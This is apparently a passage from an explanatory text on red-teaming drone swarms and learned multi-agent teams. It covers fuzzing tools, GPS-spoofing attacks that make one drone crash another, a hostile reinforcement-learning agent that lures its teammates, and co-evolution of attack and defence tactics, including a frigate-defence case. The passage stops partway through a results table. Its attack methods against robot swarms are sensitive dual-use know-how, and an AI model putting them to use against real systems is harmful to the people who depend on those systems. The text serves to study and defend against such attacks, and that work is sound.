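The tool turns each rule into a margin. If the safe distance is 1 metre, a drone 1.5 metres from an obstacle has a margin of 0.5, and a drone at 0.8 metres has a margin of −0.2. The tool rescales the five margins, adds them up for each drone and averages the totals over the swarm to get a robustness score. Like the centroid, this average has the drawback that one drone's low margins barely change it in a large swarm.

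To save time, RSFuzz looks for the Blue drone likely to have the most influence on the others, based on how close its neighbours are and how influential they are in turn. It simulates several positions for a Red drone near that drone, picks the one that lowers the robustness score most, and repeats the process at the next step. SwarmFlawFinder instead uses one strategy for a whole mission.

Zhou and colleagues ran each tool on 2,000 missions of Adaptive Swarm with four drones. SwarmFlawFinder caused 1,521 failures and RSFuzz caused 1,803. A second version of RSFuzz caused 1,947, but 1,803 is the fairer figure because the second version lets an attacker appear instantly anywhere around the chosen Blue drone, which no real aircraft can do.

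Most of RSFuzz's success came from combining its choice of target drone with its choice of position for Red. Random attacks caused 278 failures. Targeting the influential drone but placing Red at random caused 373, and using the robustness score to position Red against a randomly chosen drone caused 514. Using both methods together caused 1,803.

RSFuzz also found new kinds of flaw in Adaptive Swarm. One part of the program assigns each drone a place in the formation without checking for obstacles, and another steers the drone there while avoiding them. If a Red drone occupies the assigned place, the Blue drone swerves and can hit a neighbour. Blue drones hit each other in 10% of failures with four drones and 68% with eight.

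Yet RSFuzz missed all three stalled or slow missions that SwarmFlawFinder had found in Adaptive Swarm, including the centroid flaw. Zhou and colleagues explain that the distance to obstacles dominated the score in this crowded setting, so the search drove drones into crashes before they could get stuck. They suggest giving progress towards the goal more weight. A tester who compared the tools only by the number of failed missions would have chosen RSFuzz and missed the centroid flaw.

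The count of flaws also depends on what the tester calls a failure. Jung and colleagues counted collisions between Blue drones as failures and found three flaws of that kind in Pietro's algorithm. Zhou and colleagues excluded these collisions because the algorithm's designer had not treated them as failures and had written no rule to prevent them. Anyone planning to use the algorithm on real drones would presumably want to count them.

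### One misled drone

Red can attack without a drone of its own by misleading one of Blue's. Yao and colleagues simulated a GPS attack in which a false position for one drone causes a different drone to crash. They tested two well-known algorithms: Vicsek, which flies a group in formation to a destination past a single obstacle, and Olfati-Saber, which explores an area with 14 obstacles. They ran 100 missions for each combination of three swarm sizes and two sizes of GPS error. Their success rate is the share of missions in which their tool found a way to cause a collision or stop a drone from making progress.

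The first tool's success rate on Vicsek averaged 48.8%, ranging from 21% with five drones and the smaller error to 74% with fifteen drones and the larger one. The tool flies one normal mission, draws a graph of which drones influence which, and starts with the pairs that look most promising. On Vicsek, using the graph instead of picking pairs at random raised the success rate from 5% to 49% in the five-drone test with the larger error. But the graph did not capture the different way drones influence one another in Olfati-Saber, so the tool spent its time on the wrong pairs and found no attacks. Its method of refining an attack could also overshoot the right values.

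The second tool simulates every pair of drones to see whether misleading one changes the other's path. It took about four times as long as the first tool on Vicsek, but averaged 60.2% there and 86.5% on Olfati-Saber.

The two algorithms fail for nearly opposite reasons. Vicsek prioritises formation over avoiding obstacles, so a drone that follows a misled neighbour can hit an obstacle. Olfati-Saber prioritises avoiding obstacles, and a drone may stop to avoid one. If its neighbours hem it in, another Blue drone can run into it. Reversing the priorities would therefore replace one weakness in the swarm with another.

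Yao and colleagues attribute the higher success rate on Olfati-Saber partly to the number of possible collisions. With five drones and one obstacle, there are five possible drone-obstacle collisions and ten possible drone-drone collisions. With fifteen drones, the numbers are 15 and 105. The missions also differed in their obstacles and tasks, so the two percentages are not a fair ranking of the algorithms.

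The researchers recommend tuning a swarm with sensor errors in mind and checking GPS readings against a drone's other sensors. Larger swarms and missions in which a drone normally passes close to an obstacle were more vulnerable, so they deserve stricter protection. All the results come from simulations without wind or other disturbances.

### A hostile member of a learned team

Weaknesses in a learned policy cannot be traced to a line of code, as those in hand-written rules often can. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tests learned teams by turning one member hostile. The other members keep their trained policies, while the hostile member, Red, learns by reinforcement how to make them fail. Red cannot see inside the other policies or alter what their sensors report. It has access to the full state of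 the simulation during training, but afterwards it must act on its own observations. Earlier work had trained such adversarial policies for two-player games, where Red has only one opponent to influence.

At each step, Red receives the reward

Red's reward = r + λ × I

where r measures the harm to the team, I measures Red's influence on its teammates, and λ sets how much influence counts. The harm in r may take a long time to appear and may depend on several teammates at once. The influence term rewards Red earlier, for steering individual teammates in a harmful direction.

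An obvious way to measure influence is mutual information, or how much better one can predict a teammate's next action by knowing Red's current one:

mutual information = uncertainty about the teammate's action − uncertainty that remains once Red's action is known

But Red can increase this number without influencing its teammates. If it chooses actions that match what they were about to do anyway, the second term shrinks. Li and colleagues drop that term so that Red gets credit only for changing its teammates' behaviour.

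Red also tries to steer each teammate toward a specific action, because making a teammate act unpredictably does not necessarily hurt the team. A second learning agent chooses these target actions and learns by trial and error which combinations do the most damage. Another network predicts what each teammate will do, averaged over the actions Red might take. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, I is the negative of the total gap between predictions and targets.

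For example, suppose a teammate has three possible actions with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is the third action. The gap is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.8. If Red's behaviour changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the gap falls to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0, and Red's reward rises by 0.8λ.

The attack became weaker when the researchers restored the term that the one-way measure drops, and in one simulated robot task it did worse than an attack with no influence term. Increasing λ didn't always help. Of the values they tried, 0.1 worked best in a combat game and 1 worked best in the robot task.

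Li and colleagues compared their method with four earlier attacks on twelve simulated tasks. Half were battles in the video game StarCraft II, and half required several agents to control the joints of one robot. Their method did best on ten of the twelve.

In a StarCraft battle of ten against eleven, some members of Red's team took a longer route, so the first to arrive faced the whole enemy force alone. Once the fighting began, the members also shot at different enemies. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that teams in this game do well by attacking the weakest enemy together, which requires them to agree on which enemy that is. Suppose ten agents face ten enemies that each take ten hits to destroy. If all the agents shoot at the same enemy until it is destroyed and then move to the next, they destroy nine enemies in nine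 volleys. If each agent shoots at a different enemy, they destroy none in that time. They land 90 hits either way, so testing each agent's marksmanship would not reveal the problem.

The team also tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots, one of them hostile, in an indoor arena. The robots had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Red's score was based on the distances between the robots. Over ten trials per method, the new attack scored 5.43 higher on average than the best earlier attack, a statistically significant difference. Under the earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one teammate left the group to join the hostile robot.

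The trials show that a learned lure can work on physical robots, but the damage was much smaller than in the StarCraft battles, since most of the team still gathered. The score also includes the hostile Red robot's distance from the others, so it gains something just by driving away. Measuring only the distances between the nine Blue robots would better show how much coordination the team lost.

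## Letting both sides adapt

Ranjeet and colleagues stopped after repairing their coastal patrol once, without letting Red adapt to the change. Co-evolution keeps adapting both sides automatically, so each repair to Blue is soon tested against a Red evolved to get around it.

### How the loop works

*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* describes competitive co-evolution as two evolutionary algorithms, one breeding Blue tactics and the other Red, that interact only when tactics are scored. The simulator plays a Blue tactic against a Red one, and each algorithm turns the result into a score for its own side. The two algorithms can also be of different types. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, mentions a system in which attacks on a group of AI agents evolve while the defending agents use reinforcement learning.

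The sides can adapt in turn or at the same time. Roach, Thompson and Marks, in *Emergent Behaviors of Multi-Objective Multi-State Swarms in Dynamic Underwater Scenarios*, used turns. They simulated two swarms that each tried to destroy the other's base while guarding their own, and evolved them as follows:

1. Fill two populations with random teams.
2. Freeze the second population and pick one of its teams at random as the opponent.
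3. Have every team in the first population play 30 games against that opponent, and rank the teams by score.
4. Delete the lower half of the ranking, copy the upper half, and make small random changes to the copies.
5. Repeat for a set number of generations, usually 100. Then freeze the first population and evolve the second against the first's best team.

If the two sides take turns adapting, each turn is an ordinary one-sided search, and scores within it are comparable. If both sides adapt at the same time, the current Blues play the current Reds, and then both populations breed. Neither side spends long optimizing against one particular opponent, but the opponents change every generation, so scores from different generations are not directly comparable.

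The experimenter must also choose how many opponents each tactic meets. Using one opponent takes the least computation. With 20 Blue tactics and 20 replicates of each match, a generation then takes 400 simulations. Playing all 20 Blues against all 20 Reds takes 8,000, although each match provides a score for both sides. A compromise is to play each tactic against a small sample of opponents, which may include stored ones from earlier generations. The algorithm then combines the results, usually by averaging them. It could instead use the worst result, which would favour tactics with no bad match-ups.

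These choices matter because a tactic's score depends on the opponents it faces. In the invented interception rates used earlier, a concentrated Blue stops 80% of a massed attack and 20% of a split one, while a spread-out Blue stops 50% of a massed attack and 80% of a split one. If eight of ten Reds mass and two split, concentrating averages 0.68 and spreading averages 0.56. If two mass and eight split a few generations later, spreading averages 0.74 and concentrating averages 0.32, less than half its earlier score, even though the tactic hasn't changed.

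Roach and colleagues saw large jumps of this kind. Their first population quickly earned excellent scores, but only against a team with random rules. The second population then had to start against a well-evolved opponent and scored badly. This pattern repeated for almost a thousand generations before the second population caught up. Roach and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from such scores whether either side is improving. After about 1,200 generations the two sides were evenly matched, which they took as a sign that evolution had optimised both. But two mediocre swarms could also be evenly matched, so a test against a third swarm would have been better evidence.

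### Seven fast boats against a frigate

In 2009, Lauren and colleagues tried out Automated Co-Evolution (ACE), a system developed by Singapore's DSO National Laboratories. In their scenario, a Blue frigate protects a lightly armed troop carrier from seven Red boats. Three are suicide bombers, and the other four carry rocket-propelled grenades with a range of 100 metres. Red succeeds if it damages the carrier at all.

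Blue can detect vessels 20 kilometres away, but more than 30 neutral ships are in the area, and Blue may not fire on a boat until it comes within 500 metres and reveals its intent. At its top speed of 35 knots, a Red boat needs about 22 seconds to get from 500 metres to grenade range of a stationary target. If the carrier flees at its top speed of 28 knots, a boat chasing from behind needs almost two minutes. Blue's movements can therefore greatly affect how long it has to shoot.

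ACE could change three numbers for Blue: how aggressively the frigate went for the attackers, how closely it stayed with the carrier, and how widely two small scout boats spread out. For Red, it could change 14 numbers, which set a starting position and a waypoint for each boat, both along the width of the map. The algorithm ranked plans by the carrier's losses and used Red's losses to break ties.

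In each of five rounds, ACE evolved a Blue plan and then a Red plan to counter it. The process took about 28,000 simulations and 20 hours on a computing cluster. With 20 replicates per plan, that is enough to score about 1,400 plans, or 140 in each of the ten searches, compared with 1,000 for Red alone in the coastal search.

Lauren and colleagues also ran two variants. In one, four Red boats came from the north and three from the south. In the other, the frigate fought without its main gun and its rapid-fire close-defence gun, as if the risk to bystanders had ruled them out. The table gives the average number of carriers lost per run. Since there was only one carrier, 0.95 means that Red succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

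| Round | Side that has just adapted | Original scenario | Split attack | Weakened frigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Red | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | Blue | 0 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Red | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Blue | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Red | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Blue | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Red | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Blue | 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Red | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

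In the original scenario, the frigate learned to follow behind the fleeing carrier, which surprised the team. From there it could watch over the carrier, separate the attackers and destroy them one by one. Red responded by sending all its boats in at once, leaving the carrier little time or space to escape. In another plan, Red sent massed waves to overwhelm the frigate so that at least one boat could get past.

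### Why the scores alternate

Lauren and colleagues call this outcome cyclic. The scores do alternate, but almost any tactics would produce that pattern when Blue and Red take turns adapting, because the computer records each score just after one side has adapted to the other's latest plan.

If both sides improved steadily, so that each new Blue beat every Red so far and each new Red beat every Blue so far, the carrier's losses would go 0, 1, 0, 1. The losses could follow the same pattern if both sides kept returning to the same few tactics. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have to play plans from different rounds against each other. If the Blue of round five lost to the Red of round one, Blue would have lost the ability to stop an old attack. Lauren and colleagues report no such matches, so their results are compatible with real cycling but do not demonstrate it.

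The study lists a "comparison size" of 1 but does not define it. It may mean that each plan played against only one opposing plan, presumably the latest winner. If so, nothing in the search would have stopped Blue from losing its ability to defend against earlier attacks.

The losses after Red's turns are more informative, because each comes from a fresh attempt to beat a fixed Blue. In the original scenario, they fell from 0.95 and 0.85 in the first two rounds to between 0.35 and 0.4 in the last three. With 20 runs per plan, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.35 and 0.4, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.85 to 0.35. Lauren and colleagues concluded that Blue had found a stable defence after the second round. This is plausible, but Red searched only 140 plans and could have missed a better attack.

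The zeros are weaker evidence. A Blue plan that lost the carrier 14% of the time on average would get through 20 runs without a loss about one time in twenty. ACE also kept the best of many plans, which favours plans that got lucky in their test runs. Each zero applies only to the Red plan that Blue had just adapted to.

The split attack shows that the defence seemed stable largely because Red's options were limited. ACE could move the boats only along the width of the map, so Red could not have discovered an attack from two sides in the original scenario. Once the researchers placed boats to the north and south, Red's success rate after its own turns rose to between 90% and 100%. The larger northern group lured the frigate away from the carrier, and the southern boats went round the frigate and attacked.

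Blue could still find a good defence against any particular split attack, with average losses between 0.05 and 0.35, but it could not find one that still worked after Red's next turn to adapt. A commander in this situation might do better by choosing unpredictably among several defences, but ACE evolved only single plans.

With the weakened frigate, Blue lost the carrier in at least 80% of runs even when it had just adapted. A search that evolved only Red would have found near-certain success for Red in both variants and would not have revealed this difference. Letting Blue adapt as well showed that better tactics could help against a known split attack but were little use without the guns. Lauren and colleagues therefore suggest that Blue may need additional forces if sea trials show that its weapons work poorly against small boats. However, their search let Blue adjust only three numbers,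 so a more inventive defence might have coped better.

### An arms race between swarms

*Competitive Evolution of Tactical Multiswarm Dynamics* (Yu, Thompson and Marks, 2013) applied turn-taking to two swarms, one attacking and the other defending a VIP. It followed Yu's 2011 master's thesis, *Optimizing multi-agent dynamics for underwater tactical applications*, which also pitted two swarms against each other, in that case over a fixed point. Both use swarm inversion, in which the designer starts with the desired result and an algorithm searches for rules that produce it.

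The 2013 paper describes a "toggled behavioral arms race", in which the two swarms took turns evolving. The attackers developed rushing, splitting up and baiting. The defenders developed proactive and reactive tactics, with varying success.

Splitting and baiting also appeared among the boats that attacked the frigate, and some of the evolved boats in the coastal study served as distractions. Similar attacks in three separate simulations are some evidence that the tactics don't depend on a quirk in one program. But the similarity may also come from a shortcut that simple simulations share, such as a defender that automatically goes after nearby enemies. That defender is easy to lure away, while a human crew might ignore the bait.

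Counting the instructions that tactics use can reveal an arms race that the scores don't show. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) did this in a simulated battle where archers were both the deadliest and the most fragile units. Over 16 generations, the share of Red's best tactics that used an instruction to attack the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40%. Over almost the same period, Blue's use of an instruction to heal archers rose from 1% to 30%. Each side appears to have been responding to the other, but neither instruction became common in the other two repetitions of the experiment. A single co-evolutionary run shows one way that a contest can develop, so an analyst who wants to know which attacks are likely needs several runs.

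### Surveillance drones and intruders

In *A competitive Predator-Prey approach to enhance surveillance by UAV swarms*, Stolfi, Brust and colleagues (2021) included repeated runs in their test. Their drones, the predators, patrol a restricted area that intruders, the prey, try to enter. One genetic algorithm adjusts the drones to detect as many intruders as possible, while another adjusts the intruders to get past them.

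The drones' movements are based on CACOC (Chaotic Ant Colony Optimisation for Coverage), an existing method designed to make a swarm cover an area. Stolfi and colleagues added new adjustable parameters to it and used co-evolution to set them. They ran the algorithm 30 times on each of six scenarios.

They then held "master tournaments", totalling 1.8 million evaluations, in which the best drones and intruders from the different runs played each other. This is a much better test than the scores from training, because drones that had adapted only to the intruders in their own run would probably do badly. With 16 drones, the swarm detected more than 90% of intruders on average, while the original CACOC always stayed below 80%. The largest improvement over CACOC in any scenario was 126%, which would mean, for example, going from detecting 40% of intruders to about 90%.

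The researchers describe the tournament as a test against unexpected intruders. The intruders were new to the drones, but the same algorithm had produced all of them by adjusting the same parameters, so their behavior was limited to what those parameters allow.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement over CACOC came from co-evolution, because the new swarm has additional parameters as well as better-chosen settings. To isolate the effect of adapting intruders, one could tune the same parameters against fixed intruders and enter the resulting drones in the same tournament.

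### Pairing each plan with its most dangerous opponent

A master tournament identifies the strongest tactics on each side, but an analyst may need the Red that most threatens the plan under consideration, which isn't always the one with the best overall record.

The invented interception rates also illustrate this. Suppose eight of ten Blues hold a reserve and two concentrate. Blue stops 20% of massed attacks when it holds a reserve and 80% when it concentrates, an average of 32%. It stops 50% of split attacks when it holds a reserve and 20% when it concentrates, an average of 44%. Massing is therefore Red's better tactic against this mix of Blues. If the algorithm returned only the massing Red, an analyst who favoured concentrating would see it stop 80% of massed attacks but would not learn that it stops only 20% of split attacks.

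In *Red Teaming with Coevolution*, Hingston and Preuss (2011) argue that red teaming differs enough from other uses of co-evolution to justify algorithms designed for it. Their algorithm evolves strong strategies together with dangerous counter-strategies. The analyst gets a promising plan and the attacks most likely to defeat it, and can then decide whether the risk is acceptable or the plan needs a backup.

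They tested the algorithm on an abstract problem with some difficult characteristics, which it solved well, and on a practical red-teaming scenario, where they report that it provided useful insights. The second result is harder to judge. A researcher can design an abstract problem with a known answer, but nobody knows the most dangerous attack in a realistic scenario in advance, so a useful list of attacks may still be missing the worst one.

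### Evolving one side or both

*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* directly compares the two kinds of search in a computer security simulation, where five Blue programs defend a network against up to six Red ones. Blue loses points whenever ordinary users cannot do their work, so its best possible score is 0. The researchers evolved Blue against a fixed Red, evolved Red against a fixed Blue, and co-evolved the two. They did this with four combinations of algorithm and program design, including one in which a large language model rewrote the programs' code.

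In all four, both sides' scores fluctuated when they co-evolved, and neither side scored as high or kept its high scores for as long as when it was the only side evolving.

The fixed Red was too weak to expose any faults in the best Blue, so these results don't show that one-sided evolution produces better teams. The randomly generated Blues already included one with a perfect score of 0 against the fixed Red, which left the search no way to improve the best score. When Red could adapt, perfect scores became rare in at least one of the combinations. Blue's lower score there may simply reflect a harder test.

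The scoring method may also explain part of the gap. The researchers ran each match only twice, so a team evolving against one fixed opponent was scored on two runs. A co-evolving team played all ten members of the other population, and its score was the average of twenty runs. A score based on two runs is more likely to be high by luck. Averaging over ten opponents also hides an exceptional result against any one of them.

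The study did not test the finished teams against opponents outside their training, which the researchers list as a limitation. A fair comparison would play a Blue from each kind of search against the same held-out Reds. The experiment shows that co-evolution made high scores harder to get, but not whether it made Blue any better.

Some evidence suggests that tactics keep developing when both sides adapt. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), an attacker and a team of defenders adapted to each other, and the defenders' survival time rose and fell during training. When the researchers stopped one side from adapting, the other side's tactics soon stopped developing. That isn't necessarily a fault in the one-sided search, since a team that has found a good answer to a frozen opponent has little reason to change. Such a search may be enough for a tester who wants to know how to beat one particular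 Blue, but a designer who wants Blue to learn about attacks nobody has thought of needs a Red that keeps changing.

The extra pressure requires more computing time. In the network study, each population had ten teams, so a generation of one-sided evolution took ten matches, or twenty to evolve each side separately. A generation of co-evolution took a hundred, because every Blue team played every Red team. With the same number of simulations, the researchers could have evolved each side separately five times from different random starts.

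## Why the two sides can chase each other without improving

The alternating scores from Automated Co-Evolution could have come from both sides improving or from both repeating the same cycle of tactics. The invented interception rates in the opening table show how such a cycle can happen even when both sides search perfectly.

### One lap round the table

Suppose Blue begins by concentrating its drones. Red's best response is to split, which holds Blue's interception rate to 0.2. Blue's best response is then to spread out, which raises the rate to 0.8. Red switches to decoys (0.2), Blue holds a reserve (0.8), Red masses (0.2), and Blue concentrates again (0.8). After these six moves, Blue has returned to its first tactic, and Red's best response is again to split.

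Every move changes the rate by 0.6 in favour of the side that made it, so a program that compares each new tactic with the previous one against the current opponent would record a large improvement every time. But all three Blue tactics have a worst case of 0.2, so Blue is as easy to beat after a hundred cycles as it was at the start, and more computing power would only make the cycles faster.

The two sides can chase each other without improving because "beats" can be an intransitive relation. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) calls a relation R intransitive if s₁ R s₂ and s₂ R s₃ do not always imply s₁ R s₃. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. The paper distinguishes cycles in the game itself from cycles in the search. In a search cycle, generation 2 beats generation 1 and generation 3 beats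 generation 2, but generation 3 may not beat generation 1.

Blue tactics fight only Red tactics, so any cycle has to alternate between the two sides. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes a cycle with four tactics. The first population uses A, which beats the second population's B. The second population switches to C, which beats A, and the first responds with D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the second population returns to B and the first returns to A. In this example, C is genetically similar to B, and D to A. Evolution can then return to an old tactic through a few small mutations, while reaching a new tactic that beats all the others may take many more.

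### Separating skill from cycles

Few contests are as circular as the opening table. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games lie on a spectrum, from those with no cycles to those in which every player belongs to the same cycle. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that a game can be divided into a part of each kind. Their theorem covers games in which both players choose from the same set of tactics and one side's gain is the other's loss. The payoff φ when tactic v meets tactic w is then

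φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

A tactic v's rating, f(v), is its average payoff against all opponents and measures its skill. The difference between two tactics' ratings is the transitive part of the payoff between them, and the cyclic part, c, is what remains. The cyclic part averages zero for each tactic over all its opponents, so any advantage in this part against some opponents comes with a disadvantage against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that this division is unique.

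Blue and Red usually choose from different sets of tactics. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the division to any two-player game. For a table in which every tactic counts equally, it can be written as

u(b, r) = m + skill(b) − skill(r) + c(b, r)

where m is the average of the whole table, skill(b) is how far Blue's row average lies above m, and skill(r) is how far Red's column average lies below it. Take another invented example, in which Blue has an old patrol plan and a new one, and Red can fly high or low.

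| Blue's tactic | Red flies high | Red flies low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Old patrol | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The new patrol has a skill of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and flying high has a skill of 0.6 − 0.65 = −0.05. From skill alone, the new patrol should intercept 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.75 of the high-flying drones. It intercepts 0.9, so the cyclic part is 0.15. The cyclic part is also 0.15 for the old patrol against low-flying drones, and it is −0.15 in the other two cells.

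The two sides cycle even though the new patrol is better on average and has a better worst case. Red flies low against the new patrol, so Blue returns to the old one, which gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. Red then flies high, and Blue goes back to the new patrol. If the search stops while Blue is using the old patrol, it returns the worse plan.

In the opening table every row and column averages 0.5, so all the skills are zero and only the cyclic part is left. If faster interceptors added 0.1 to every entry, the two sides would chase each other as before, with rates alternating between 0.3 and 0.9. But Blue's worst case would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, so oscillating scores don't rule out progress.

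The division also depends on which tactics the analyst has found. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a tactic that seems inferior to another may belong to a cycle that the analyst has only partly seen. Spreading out does better than holding a reserve by 0.3 against both attacks other than decoys. A tester who hadn't thought of decoys would sensibly discard the reserve, even though it is Blue's best answer to them.

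### The Red Queen problem

In a real search nobody has the complete table, because the program mostly records how the current Blue does against the current Red. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller wrote about how hard it is to track progress from such records, and they linked this difficulty to the Red Queen. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that they must run as fast as they can to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen had used the character in 1973 to describe species that must keep adapting just to keep up with their competitors.

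A flat score may mean that both sides have stopped changing, that both are improving at the same rate, or that both are getting worse. High scores are just as ambiguous. In Richter's example, one of five players wins all four of its games, but the results alone don't show whether that player is good or the other four are poor.

Cliff and Miller proposed saving the best tactic from each generation and playing it against the opponents of earlier generations. Thomas Miconi later distinguished three kinds of progress, which *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) uses in a comparison of search methods:

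- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including ones the search has never produced.

Each lap round the opening table consists entirely of local progress. Cross-play between generations reveals this. Suppose the program saves both sides' tactics each time Red has replied to a new Blue:

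| | Red 1 (split) | Red 2 (decoys) | Red 3 (mass) | Red 4 (split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 (concentrate) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Blue 2 (spread) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Blue 3 (reserve) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Blue 4 (concentrate) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Training tests only the pairings on the diagonal, where Red has just adapted and Blue scores 0.2, and those immediately below it, where Blue has just adapted and scores 0.8. In the first column, Blue 2 stopped 80% of the split attack, Blue 3 stopped 50% and Blue 4 stopped 20%. If Blue had made lasting historical progress, these rates would have stayed high down the column. The fourth row is identical to the first, which shows that Blue is back where it started.

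Real cross-play tables are larger and less tidy. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, evolved simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube. A full table for 500 generations would have needed 250,000 matches, so they sampled about every tenth generation, which took 2,500. In one run, most of the first population's champions after the twelfth sample had similar records, a sign that evolution had settled on one type of creature and was only making small adjustments. The champions at samples 31 and 46 beat a group of opponents that neighbouring champions lost to, so the population had evidently gained this ability twice and lost it both times.

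Even a perfect table from one run would establish only historical progress, because the two sides developed against each other. Testing a tactic against later opponents gives some evidence of global progress, since the tactic never met them in training. Opponents from independent runs provide a stronger test. No table can include every possible opponent, so global progress can only be estimated.

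### When the chase stops

In 1979, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs listed cycling as one of four possible long-term outcomes of an arms race. In the other three, one side wipes out the other, one side reaches its best possible form and prevents the other from doing so, or both settle into a local optimum, where no small change helps either.

Disengagement is the simulation equivalent of wiping out the other side. One side wins so completely that the scores no longer separate good tactics from bad ones. If all twenty Blue tactics lose every engagement, they all score zero and the algorithm picks parents at random. The winning side has the same problem, because all its tactics have perfect scores.

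Learning slows well before that point. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, the chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the difference between two ratings. A small gain in skill raises the chance of winning, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 in an even contest and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time, so the same gain has about a twenty-fifth of the effect. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that training against a much weaker opponent therefore provides almost no signal. Noise makes this worse because a tactic that wins 98% of the time and one that wins 99% will each usually win 20 trials out of 20.

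In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, an attacker sends units down a ten-lane board towards four defenders. When the attacker trained against defenders that moved at random, it won in 14 steps on average and used flanking attacks in only 13.7% of games. An attacker that trained against learning defenders used them in 94% of games. The random defenders were so easy to beat that flanking gained the attacker very little.

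Designers can reduce the risk by handicapping the stronger side or by giving partial credit. Simione and Nolfi did both with predator and prey robots. They adjusted the top speeds so that neither side would always win, and scored the predators by how quickly they caught the prey. In an earlier experiment, Nolfi and Floreano gave a predator 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise, according to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015). Predators that always miss then score 0 whether they miss by a centimetre or a metre.

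Researchers call it a mediocre stable state when both sides get stuck in a local optimum. Suppose Red masses its drones, Blue concentrates its defences, and the interception rate is 0.8. Red could cut the rate to 0.2 by splitting its drones, but that might require changing several settings at once, each of which makes the attack worse on its own. If the algorithm tries only small changes, Red keeps massing and Blue has no reason to change. Because the interception rate stays high and steady, the analyst may conclude that Blue has found a robust defence, even though a split attack would still reduce the rate to 0.2.

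### Keeping old opponents

A program that keeps past opponents can avoid cycling through the same tactics. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a hall of fame, an archive that stores the best tactic of each generation. New tactics then have to do well against both the archived tactics and the latest opponent.

The opening table shows how this dampens the chase. Blue concentrates, Red splits, and Blue spreads out, as before, but Red now responds to both tactics Blue has used. Against those two, massing gives Blue an average of 0.65, splitting 0.5 and decoys 0.35, so Red chooses decoys. Blue then responds to both splitting and decoys. Spreading averages 0.5 against them and holding a reserve averages 0.65, so Blue gains 0.15 by switching, compared with 0.6 when it considered only the latest attack. Once Blue's archive contains all three of its tactics, every Red attack averages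 0.5, so Red gains nothing by changing again.

The archive has ended the chase, but Blue's latest tactic still has a worst case of 0.2. To guarantee 0.5, Blue would have to choose at random among all three stored tactics before each engagement, as in the equal mix. An engineer who keeps only the final tactic loses that guarantee. Some later methods, such as policy-space response oracles, calculate during training how often to use each tactic in such a mix.

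Archives can also hinder a search. Nolfi and Floreano evolved predator and prey robots with and without a hall of fame, an archive of past opponents. According to Miconi and Channon, the robots that trained against the archive were better at beating their own ancestors, but this progress did not always carry over to opponents from other runs. In some circumstances they lost to robots that had evolved without the archive.

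One reason may be that the archive gives old opponents more and more weight. After 500 generations, the newest opponent is one of 500, so a tactic can earn a good score while losing to it. Many stored opponents may also be nearly identical. Simione and Nolfi therefore looked for a way to reward general ability without storing every ancestor.

### Robots that kept improving

Simione and Nolfi simulated wheeled robots 17 centimetres across in a walled arena three metres square. A predator had 100 seconds to touch a prey. Each robot's neural network had 442 adjustable numbers, and each side had a population of 80.

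Their algorithm picks ten robots from one side and evolves them against ten opponents for 100 generations. It then tests the ten evolved robots and the 80 originals against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80 of the 90. The 70 opponents left out of the training serve as a check. For example, if a mutation raises a robot's score by 0.1 against the ten training opponents but lowers it by 0.05 against the other 70, its average over all 80 changes by (10 × 0.1 − 70 × 0.05) / 80, or about −0.03. Selection against the ten alone would favor the mutation, but it lowers the robot's score in the final test.

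The researchers compared three versions of the algorithm over 150,000 generations, with five runs each. The standard version chose ten training opponents that differed in which robots could beat them, and gave extra credit for doing well against strong opponents. The simplified version kept the final check but dropped both features. The plain version had no check and evaluated every robot against all 80 opponents in each generation. The table gives the last generation at which cross-play showed a significant improvement over earlier generations.

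| Version | Historical progress, predators | Historical progress, prey | Global progress, predators | Global progress, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 130,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
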